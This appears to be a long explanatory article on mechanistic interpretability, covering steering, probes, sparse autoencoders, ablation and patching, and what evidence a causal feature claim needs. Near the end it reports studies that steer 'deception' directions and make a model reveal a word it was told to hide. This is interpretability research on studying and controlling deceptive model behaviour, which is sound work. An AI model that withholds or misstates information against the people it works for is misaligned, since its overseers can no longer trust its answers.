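# Replication standards for interpretability findings and confidence in causal feature claims

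## How features are found and steered in language models

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. Much of its work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, concerns features, which are internal patterns that researchers link to a concept such as a landmark, a programming error or flattery. A causal feature claim is a claim that a specific feature causes a specific behaviour. The evidence is usually that the model wrote something different after researchers changed the feature. Other researchers who try to repeat the experiment often cannot do so exactly.

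In an invented case, a laboratory finds a feature for flattery in its chatbot. When the laboratory turns the feature up, the chatbot starts to praise bad poems. Nobody outside the laboratory can examine the chatbot's internals, so a university group uses a different method to look for flattery in a model that anyone can download. When the group turns up what it found, this model also praises bad poems, though less reliably. The second result is consistent with the first, but how much more should a reader now believe that the laboratory's feature causes flattery in the laboratory's chatbot?

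Whether one group has replicated another's finding about a feature depends a good deal on what each group did to its model. "Turning up a feature" can refer to several different operations on several kinds of object, so two groups can both use the phrase correctly without having done the same thing.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts run interpretability experiments. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers revise one after another. Researchers call the list at a given layer and token an activation. They call the running list, to which each layer adds its result, the residual stream. After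 the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Every later layer works from the residual stream, so a change made halfway up the stack carries through to the text that comes out.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose that at layer 10, on the last token of a prompt, the activation is

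x = (2, 1, 3).

A direction is another list of the same length. Let it be d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. To find how much of d the activation contains, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. To steer, a researcher chooses a strength, say 5, and adds that multiple of the direction:

x + 5d = (2, 1, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 3).

Layer 11 now receives (5, 5, 3) instead of (2, 1, 3). The amount of d has risen from 2 to 7, and the third number is unchanged because d has a zero there. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the general form as x + αd, where α is the steering strength. Steering does not change the model's weights, the parameters set during training.

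All of this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, distinguishes a weak version (some concepts are directions) from a strong one (all of them are). A steering experiment relies only on the weak version, and only for the concept being steered.

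Two researchers who look for the same concept will rarely arrive at identical lists, so they usually measure how close their directions are with cosine similarity. For directions of length 1, this is the same multiply-and-add as before, so d scores 0.96 against (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0 against (0, 0, 1). *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering a model towards several values at once, explains that a score near 1 means the two directions point almost the same way, and a score near 0 means they are almost perpendicular. The comparison makes sense only within one model. The first number in one model's activations does not correspond to the first number in another's, and the lists may not even have the same length. The university group in the invented case therefore cannot directly compare its flattery direction with the laboratory's.

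### Three ways to obtain a feature

The least compute-intensive method is a difference of means. Researchers collect one set of texts that shows the concept and one that does not, record the activations at some layer, average them within each set, and subtract the second average from the first. If flattering replies average (3, 5, 2) and plain ones average (0, 1, 2), the difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the d of the example above. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used an early version of the method with only one pair of opposed prompts, such as one for love and one for hate.

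The method yields one candidate direction for each layer and token position, so researchers have to choose among them. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that some researchers pick by hand the candidate that steers most strongly or most legibly, while others use a statistical score. The direction also includes every average difference between the two sets, even unwanted ones. If the flattering replies are also longer, d partly reflects length.

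A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. They label a set of texts as flattering or not, then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w · x + b, where x is the activation, is high for the flattering texts and low for the rest. The weights of this linear probe form a direction that researchers can use for steering. This direction may differ from the difference of means for the same texts, because fitting selects the weights that best separate the two labels, and these may ignore a large average difference if it is noisy. Fitting a probe does not change the model, and an activation can carry information about flattery that does not affect the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses about causes and interventions to confirm them.

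Both of these methods begin with a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins without one. It is a second, much shallower network, which researchers train on a very large number of activations from the first. One half, the encoder, converts an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum

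x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

in which b is a constant list and each dᵢ is a direction that the SAE has learned. The recipe in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, trains the SAE to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …).

The double bars stand for length. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, which makes the autoencoder sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because without them, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

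The dictionary has far more directions than the activation has numbers. The reason is a second hypothesis, superposition, which is the idea that a model may represent more concepts than its activations have numbers by giving them almost perpendicular directions and using only a few at a time. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

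Those features don't come with names. Researchers, or another language model, look through the texts on which a feature is strongest and write a label that seems to fit. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. A difference of means or a probe starts with a concept and builds a direction to match it, while an SAE produces directions that someone then has to interpret. "Feature" can mean either kind of direction, and Sharkey and colleagues note that many authors now say "latent" for the SAE kind because "feature" had come to mean too many things.

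### Three ways to intervene

Steering with a difference of means or a probe is the addition shown above. With an SAE, researchers more often clamp the feature, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen set out the steps. Run the encoder and decoder on x, and keep the part that the reconstruction missed, x − x̂. Overwrite the strength of the one feature with the chosen value. Decode again, add back the missing part, and pass the result on to the next layer. Everything except the one feature cancels out, and what remains is

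x + (c − f)d,

where c is the chosen value and f the strength that the encoder had computed. If f was 2 and the researcher fixes it at 7, the result is (5, 5, 3) once more. On a token where f was 0, the same clamp adds 7d. So a clamp brings the feature to the same level on every token, whereas plain steering adds the same amount to every token, and a "strength of 7" in one paper may not be comparable with a "strength of 7" in another.

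In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum value, the model identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), the company's announcement, describes the model answering a question about how to spend $10 by recommending a drive across the bridge and paying the toll.

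Ablation goes the other way and takes something out. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the activation's share of it. In the example x contains 2 units of d, so the result is

x − 2d = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3),

and the multiply-and-add with d now gives exactly zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this at every layer, so that no later layer receives any signal along the direction. Researchers can also ablate a whole component of the network, by overwriting its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a model. Where a steering experiment tests whether more of a feature produces the behaviour, an ablation tests whether the behaviour survives without it.

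Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the saved one, and checks how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across the layers shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If the first prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same procedure would have shown where the model represents the language of the text rather than the landmark.

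The result also depends on which run receives the copied activation. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore it, while copying the other way tests whether the activation is necessary to keep it. These tests can disagree. For example, if component C works only when A and B both do, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone stops C. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A has no effect because B still works. Two groups that patched the same model in opposite directions could therefore disagree about whether A matters without either having made a mistake.

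Researchers who repeat such experiments over many components can assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they think carries out one behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Researchers commonly judge a circuit by how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour, whether it includes anything unnecessary and whether it leaves out anything important. But Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and do not claim to have found the smallest one.

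### Seeds and access

Several of these steps involve chance. A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator and determines the random choices that follow. When researchers train an SAE, the seed sets its initial weights. In some set-ups, such as that of *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), it also determines which text samples the SAE sees. Researchers can therefore vary the seed to study how much of a feature dictionary depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that shared a model and a dataset and differed only in their initial weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one appears in an independently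 trained SAE.

The language model was also trained from a random seed, and a different seed would have produced a somewhat different model. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want several versions of the field's standard test models, each trained from a different seed. Finally, a model that picks its next token partly by chance will write different text on each run. So a report that an experiment "worked again with another seed" is hard to interpret unless readers know whether the new seed was used to sample the text, train the SAE or train the model.

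Every operation described so far requires reading the model's activations, and most require overwriting them, which in practice takes access to the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so outsiders can rerun the original experiment on the original model, then change the seed, or ablate where the first group only steered. They can do this without their own hardware. Lincroft and colleagues ran their tool through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service that hosts open-weight models and lets users intervene on them remotely. Only the developer of a closed-weight model can run these experiments on it. Everyone else can only send it text and read the text it returns, which leaves [little for them to check](#).

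Claude 3 Sonnet is a closed-weight model, and the 2024 paper does not even report its size. Members of the public who tried the bridge demonstration had only a chat window, so they could see that a steered model behaves oddly but could not repeat the experiment. For this reason, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) used a Llama model to test the paper's claims. The university group in the invented case also had to change the model, and it chose to change the method as well. If its result had differed, nobody could have said which change was responsible. If the laboratory's chatbot had been open, the group could have made one change at a time.

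## What a causal feature claim asserts

When the laboratory in the invented case reports that its feature causes flattery, it may be making as many as five claims. The university group's experiment is relevant to some of them but barely to the others. The table lists these claims for a direction d, a concept C and a behaviour B, each with an observation that would count against it.

| Component claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
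|---|---|---|
| Effect | Over a stated set of prompts, intervening on d changes B on average. | B is the same on average with and without the intervention. |
| Specificity | Intervening on d changes B more than matched interventions do. These have the same size and place and disrupt the model as much, but do not aim at C. | Matched interventions change B just as much. |
| Content | The strength of d follows C, and not something that merely tends to accompany C. | On texts where C and its companion come apart, d follows the companion. |
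| Use | When nobody intervenes, differences in d between prompts help to produce differences in B. | B survives the removal of d, or stays put when researchers copy in the whole activation from a prompt with a different value of d. |
| Generality | The other claims also hold in other models. | The same test fails in another model. |

### Where the claims come apart

Even the first claim is easy to overstate, because an effect is an average over prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of steering with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. On average, steering raised the scores of answers that showed the behaviour relative to those that did not, but it had the opposite effect on between 29% and 43% of samples, and on about half of the samples in the six datasets where it worked worst. Anyone who claims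 an effect therefore has to specify the prompts, and cannot guarantee the effect on any single one.

An intervention is likely to have an effect that isn't specific to its target concept when the directions for different concepts nearly coincide. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from a speech model, using recordings by ten speakers. It compared the directions built from one half of the speakers with those built from the other half. The angry direction had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with its own counterpart and 0.60 with surprise, while happy had 0.60 with its counterpart and 0.59 with surprise. Sad's similarity with its counterpart was 0.58 higher than with the next closest emotion. The size of this margin separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't. If steering towards anger changes the voice, the change can't be attributed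 to anger in particular, because steering towards surprise at the same strength is almost the same intervention.

Changing a feature can have a specific effect even when the feature's label names the wrong concept. Ronge and colleagues examined an SAE feature in Llama 3.1 that was automatically labeled "references to coffee" but activated on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". When they turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". General disruption would be unlikely to produce that substitution. But the feature evidently follows the letters "coff", which the model reads as a token, and has little to do with the drink. The problem is less obvious in the speech study, where roughly a third of the similarity between emotion directions built from the same speakers came from the speakers' voices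 rather than the emotions.

To see how content can hold while use fails, suppose that an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 on prompts that invite flattery and −1 on the rest, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the output, but on every ordinary prompt it is 0. Now take the direction (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. Its strength is 0.71 on inviting prompts and −0.71 on the others, so it follows the concept perfectly. Copying that strength from an inviting run into an ordinary one means adding 1.41 times the direction:

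(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value that no ordinary prompt produces, and the output changes. If the researcher had copied the whole activation, the result would have been (1, 0) and the output would not have changed. The model never uses this direction, even though the direction tracks the concept and can steer the behaviour.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reported a real case of this kind. Patching one direction changed the output, and they split that direction into two parts. The part that better distinguished the two kinds of prompt had no connection to the output, while the part that drove the change distinguished them much less. They concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that interpretation.

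*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) provides a check that works whoever is right about dormancy. It compares the effect of copying a direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In the example, the part along (0.71, 0.71) raises the second number by 1 and the perpendicular part lowers it by 1, so copying the whole activation leaves it unchanged.

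This happens often with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that copying it produces the desired answer. On the benchmark CausalGym, the method typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect from a trained direction is thus weak evidence that the model uses that direction. However, comparison with the whole activation can mislead when two parts that the model does rely on have opposing effects, because the whole will then understate both. Removing d can also mislead if another component compensates for the loss.

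Generality is a claim about the other four claims, and it can hold for one and fail for another. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies directions meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually determined its answer. The researchers derived these directions from several kinds of cue in the prompts. In Gemma-3 12B, where steering affected behaviour, the directions for three of the cues were similar (cosines between 0.49 and 0.82). In Qwen-3.5 9B the directions were also moderately similar (0.30 to 0.64), but steering did nothing, so its effect on behaviour did not generalize across the two models. Whether Gemma uses the directions without steering is a separate question, because a model may well rely on a direction that has no working counterpart in other models.

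For their Llama results to bear on Claude, Ronge and colleagues had to assume that models with similar tasks, data and architectures will develop similar features, a premise they state explicitly. If it is false, their coffin result still holds for Llama and its SAEs but is much less relevant to Claude.

### From control to representation

Many papers show that steering v changes behaviour B and conclude directly that the model represents concept C and uses it for B. The full argument needs four premises.

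1. Adding v to the activations changes B.
2. Matched directions change B less.
3. The strength of v in an activation follows C and not a companion of C.
4. When nobody intervenes, differences in the strength of v help to produce differences in B.

A steering experiment establishes the first premise and, with suitable controls, the second. It provides no direct evidence about the third, which concerns the texts that activate v, or the fourth, which concerns runs without steering. The conclusion does not follow from the first two premises alone.

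Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same gap with the vocabulary of causal inference. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a researcher's question. In their case study of steering, the experiment identifies

p(y | do(h := h + αv)),

the probability of each output y when someone sets the activation h to h + αv. If this varies with α, the researcher has a handle on the behaviour. The usual claim, that the model has a refusal variable or represents honesty, has a different estimand. It asserts that v corresponds to an internal variable through which the model itself computes the behaviour. The first can be true and the second false if v mixes several concepts, if other directions would have worked as well, or if v reaches the output by a route that the model does not normally take.

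They list evidence that would narrow the gap. The direction should keep working on other kinds of text, it should affect only a limited part of the activation, and interventions on it should combine sensibly with the model's other computations. They doubt that interventions alone can settle what would have happened on one particular prompt. A language model is easier to study than a patient here, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with a changed activation and see what happens. But the rerun doesn't establish whether the change amounted to a change in C.

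Papers may often shift from one estimand to the other. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They had to judge for themselves how strong a claim a verb such as "encodes" makes, and they acknowledge that the writers may have used it out of convention. So the figure measures how easily readers could be misled and does not show that half of the findings are wrong.

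In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes two conditions for representation, which Ronge and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if U activates on instances of C and if manipulating or removing U changes the role that C plays in the prediction. For example, a network represents addition in U if U is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add once U is removed. Freiesleben doubts that individual units often meet both conditions, because many activate only weakly with their supposed concept and do not play its role.

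The definition is useful because it requires evidence from both the input and the output, and the two often point to different features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gave every SAE feature one score for how well it matches the tokens that activate it and another for its influence on the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature responded strongly to "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat the word "school". Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled for pigeons that activated on "Racing Pigeon". When they steered with it and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin.

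Both conditions must be stricter to support a claim that the model uses U. The first requires U to be active on instances of C but does not require it to be inactive elsewhere. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "climate change" that activated on more than 96% of all tokens, so it would satisfy this condition for almost any concept. They interpret the second condition to mean that manipulating the feature changes the corresponding concept in the output. The two-number direction from the flattery example meets the condition under that interpretation, although the model never uses it.

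None of this may matter to someone who only wants control, and Ronge and colleagues lean toward that view in their conclusions. They argue that regulators approve drugs on evidence about patients without knowing every molecular pathway, and that AI safety likewise needs reliable predictions of what steering will do more than it needs interpretations. Joshi and colleagues answer that an effect measured on one set of prompts is not guaranteed to hold on another, and that knowing why steering works tells researchers which assumption to check before they deploy it. They concede that extensive testing provides some of the same reassurance. The two groups disagree about how to establish an effect over a wide range of prompts, but neither claims that an effect by itself shows representation.

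### Why steering does not single out a direction

One reason for the gap is mathematical. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0) to the activation (2, 3) gives (3, 3), and adding (1, 5) gives (3, 8). The output is the same because the first number is 3 in both cases, yet the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.20. Adding (1, 500) would also produce the same output, although that direction is almost perpendicular to (1, 0). A researcher who sees only how steering affects the output cannot tell which of these directions the model really has. In statistical terms, the steering vector is not identifiable from this evidence.

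More data of the same sort will not remove a confound from a steering vector. If flattering replies exceed plain ones by 1 in the first coordinate of the activations and, because they are longer, by 5 in the second, the difference of means will get closer to (1, 5) as the sample grows. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that on most of 36 datasets, about 150 samples were enough for the vector to reach a cosine of 0.95 with one computed from 500. This is evidence that the estimate is stable, but a different method might settle just as firmly on a different direction.

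Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general result. For small strengths, the logits o after steering are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ stands for the logits without steering and J, the Jacobian, is a table of how much each logit responds to each number in the activation. The null space of J is the set of directions v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. For any such direction,

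J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ produce the same output. In the toy case J is the single row (1, 0), and (0, 5) lies in its null space. For an activation of n numbers, the null space has n − rank(J) dimensions, where the rank counts the independent directions that do affect the output. If that leaves even one, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

The proposition assumes white-box access to one layer, meaning that the researcher can read and change the activations there. It also assumes that the network is smooth enough for the approximation, that the prompts are varied, and that steering has some effect. These assumptions are not enough for the proof, which also needs the rank of J to be smaller than n. The dimensions don't guarantee this, because a model has far more logits than numbers in an activation. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to lie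 in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that the effective rank is low, but a low effective rank can mean that some directions have small effects rather than none.

A more modest version avoids both problems. Most causal feature claims concern one behaviour, measured by one number, such as the average politeness score over many prompts. Adding v at a small strength α changes that average by α(g · v), where g lists how much the average responds to each number in the activation. If activations have 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to g, and adding any of them to v doesn't change the measured effect.

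The experiments support this version better than the stronger one. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and had other models score the text. They then added random directions perpendicular to v and measured the difference in scores with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. They counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random directions per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With fifty, d ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded the threshold for politeness in Llama and sentiment in both models.

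They also compared each difference of means with a vector found by another method, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores of the steered texts differed by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. These comparisons are between steered texts, so a small difference means little unless steering itself had a large effect. In the first test, the added direction had length 1 while v was an average difference of unspecified length, so the addition may have been small compared with v.

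The logits are better evidence. Here, adding a perpendicular direction as long as v moved the logits 54% to 84% as far as steering had in Llama, and 85% to 105% as far in Qwen. A direction in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that adding the perpendicular direction changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random direction did. But the replacement changes the activation more, because it removes v and adds something nearly perpendicular, a distance of about √2 times the length of v. A model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

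Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space's size has a similar weakness. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that these varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in Llama. But a direction can affect the output even if activations never vary along it. In the flattery example, the second number never varied, yet it was the only one that could change the output. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the two kinds of null space coincide. So the experiments show that many different vectors can leave a trait score roughly unchanged, but not that those vectors are interchangeable in everything the model writes.

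### Narrowing the candidates

A defender of steering can reply that researchers can measure more than one outcome. If a second output depends on the second number in the toy activation, measuring it distinguishes (1, 0) from (1, 5). Each independent outcome rules out at most one dimension of alternatives, so a few behavioural scores will not identify a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the full set of logits might come close.

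Ablation can distinguish two vectors that have the same effect when added. For the activation (2, 3), removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), so the output falls to its level for a first number of 0. Removing (1, 5), after scaling it to length 1, leaves about (1.35, −0.27), and much of the original output remains. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that every intervention-based method faces the same limit if it judges representation by outputs alone. Their proof covers only addition, and this example shows that the conclusion does not automatically extend to other interventions. White-box access also lets researchers see which texts activate each direction, which the proof does not consider because it compares only outputs.

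The other option is to restrict in advance what counts as a candidate. An ordinary SAE does this by requiring sparsity, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse decompositions can score about equally well. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concept directions up to permutation and scaling, so their order and length are arbitrary, but no direction mixes two concepts. The paper also proves that a weaker guarantee, recovery up to any linear mixture, is not enough. If a is the direction for sentiment and b the one for topic, a + b and a − b can together describe every shift that a and b can, but steering with either changes both concepts.

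Such a guarantee depends on its assumption about the data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a collection in which sentiment and topic always change together. The method cannot learn to separate the two from such data, so the direction it returns will not be sentiment alone. The guarantee is still progress, because a researcher can check whether the pairs vary as it requires.

The reply therefore refutes the view that steering vectors must remain ambiguous whatever else researchers measure. But steering alone still doesn't show that the model uses a direction, even if that direction passes every test of uniqueness. In the flattery example, the second number is the only route to the output, yet it is inactive on every ordinary prompt.

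### Stating the assumptions

If a causal reading always rests on premises beyond the experiment, papers could at least print them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow this demand from econometrics, where authors routinely state the conditions under which their data would reveal a cause. They ask that a paper do five things:

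1. say in the abstract whether its claim is causal
2. name the strategy that supports the claim
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence
4. test each core assumption, or say how the conclusion would change without it or what finding would count against it
5. discuss what would follow if the assumptions failed

The slogan "validation is not identification" applies to SAE steering. Researchers usually validate a feature by turning it up and observing that the output changes. This shows that the feature is causally relevant, but it does not test whether the SAE found the model's own units or whether the feature would split into several others.

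Lin and Liu support the demand with two audits. In the first, one coder searched the main text of ten well-known papers and found no dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six papers discussed some of the assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole. In the second, two coders looked at thirty papers and again found no dedicated section. But they were almost certain to find none, because they had only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not include such a section.

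The second audit also found 19 or 26 papers that offered a validation metric in place of an identifying assumption, depending on how it resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper had disclosed assumptions was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear. They say their position does not depend on how common the omission is, and the argument from the four premises above does not depend on the audits either.

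Lin and Liu consider three objections. The first is that some interpretability researchers see their work as engineering and make no causal claims, in which case the rule would not apply to them. The second is that formal disclosure may be premature. Lin and Liu answer that they prescribe no particular causal framework and ask only for assumptions that the interventions already require. The third and most serious is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell real assumptions from boilerplate, and the fourth requirement gives them a way to do it. A laboratory that writes "We assume that our feature represents flattery" commits itself to very little. If it instead writes "We assume that the feature follows flattery and not length, and long, blunt replies that activate it would count against us," another group can see which texts to collect.

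## What one steering experiment can show on its own

Suppose the laboratory in the invented case has run one experiment, in which it amplified the flattery feature and the chatbot praised more bad poems than before. This result supports the laboratory's claim only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the claim were false. It may have been quite likely anyway. Strongly amplifying almost any feature might make a chatbot blander and more agreeable. The laboratory might have tried thousands of features and reported one that increased praise by chance. Or the person who scored the replies might have known which ones came from the steered model and read praise into them.

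Researchers can make each of these explanations less plausible with a control.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size changes the behaviour. | Specificity |
| Controls that damage fluency equally | The behaviour changed because the text got worse. | Specificity |
| Other features from the same dictionary | Any direction that the SAE learned would have done the same. | Specificity |
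| Several strengths, in both directions | The result depends on one lucky setting, or on disruption that occurs whichever way researchers push. | Effect and specificity |
| Ablation | The direction matters only when researchers force it. | Use |
| Held-out prompts | The feature looked good by chance on the prompts that selected it. | Effect |
| Blind scoring | The scorer's expectations produced the difference. | Effect |
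| Analysis fixed in advance | The researchers tried several analyses and kept the best. | Whichever claim the analysis tests |

Generality requires a second model, and content requires texts in which the concept and its companions come apart, so these controls establish neither.

### Comparing a feature with other pushes

The easiest control to run replaces the feature's direction with a random one of the same length (norm) at the same layer and tokens. Researchers need several, because random directions differ in their effects. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used six. A judge gave the unsteered model a score of 6.2 for fabrication. Subtracting a direction derived from instructed deception lowered the score to 1.0 at strength 0.5, compared with 4.5 to 7.0 for the random directions. The score was 1.3 at strength 1, compared with 4.1 to 10.5, and 3.7 at strength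 1.5, compared with 3.1 to 11.8. The deception direction's score is therefore below the random range at the two lower strengths but within it at the highest.

The same experiments show why comparing a feature with a random direction of equal length is not enough. When the researchers subtracted a direction taken from the model's spontaneously deceptive replies at strength 1.5, the score for deception by omission rose from 49.7 to 75.4, although it should have fallen. But the coherence rating had also dropped from 100 to 56, and a judge may well score incoherent text as omitting information. A feature can have a larger effect than a random direction of equal length simply because the model is more sensitive to it and becomes incoherent at a lower strength. To rule this out, researchers can strengthen the random intervention until both interventions damage unrelated text equally, then compare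 their effects on the behaviour.

In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether suppressing SAE features stops models from leaking personal data. They fine-tuned three models on synthetic clinical notes that ended with a name, patient ID, phone number and email address. At three layers of each model, they looked for the feature whose suppression most reduced the log-probability of each type of data, which gave 36 cases. Their control changed each token's activation by the same amount as suppressing the feature did, but in a random direction fixed throughout the passage. They call this control "coherence-matched", which refers to the constant direction, not the fluency of the text.

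Suppression appeared to work in 17 of the 36 cases when judged by log-probability alone. Only one case passed when Lee and colleagues also required that the personal data fall far enough in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and that the feature have at least five times the effect of the random directions on both measures. Even when they lowered the threshold from five times to two, only two more cases passed. At one layer of Gemma, the random directions had a larger effect on log-probability than the chosen feature for all four types of data.

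A random direction is also a weak baseline, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the directions of 20 other features from the same SAE. At layer 8 of Llama, the feature selected for names had easily outperformed the random directions, but 14 of the 20 other features outperformed it. In the one successful case, names at layer 16 of Llama, none of the 20 came close. Suppressing the names feature there also changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks by at most one point, while in two of the failed cases accuracy fell by between 12 and 34 points. General damage to the model could therefore plausibly explain at least some of the apparent successes.

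Their follow-up experiment is less informative than it looks. They ablated 150 candidate features, chosen without using log-probability, and found 97% of them indistinguishable from random directions. But they counted a feature as indistinguishable if the effect remaining after its ablation was between 0.5 and 2 times the effect remaining after ablating a random direction. A feature that removed 40% of the effect would therefore count as indistinguishable from a random direction that removed none, because the ratio would be 0.6.

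The choice of comparison features also determines what the control can show. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to reproduce a network block's output from its input. They told Qwen3-4B to keep a word hidden, asked for the word, and called the reply deceptive if the model withheld it. They kept 112 deception features that flipped a reply when steered. They compared the ten that appeared in the most prompts with 100 random groups of ten from the other 102. Turning down the top ten made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it, and the difference from the random groups was significant at p < 0.001.

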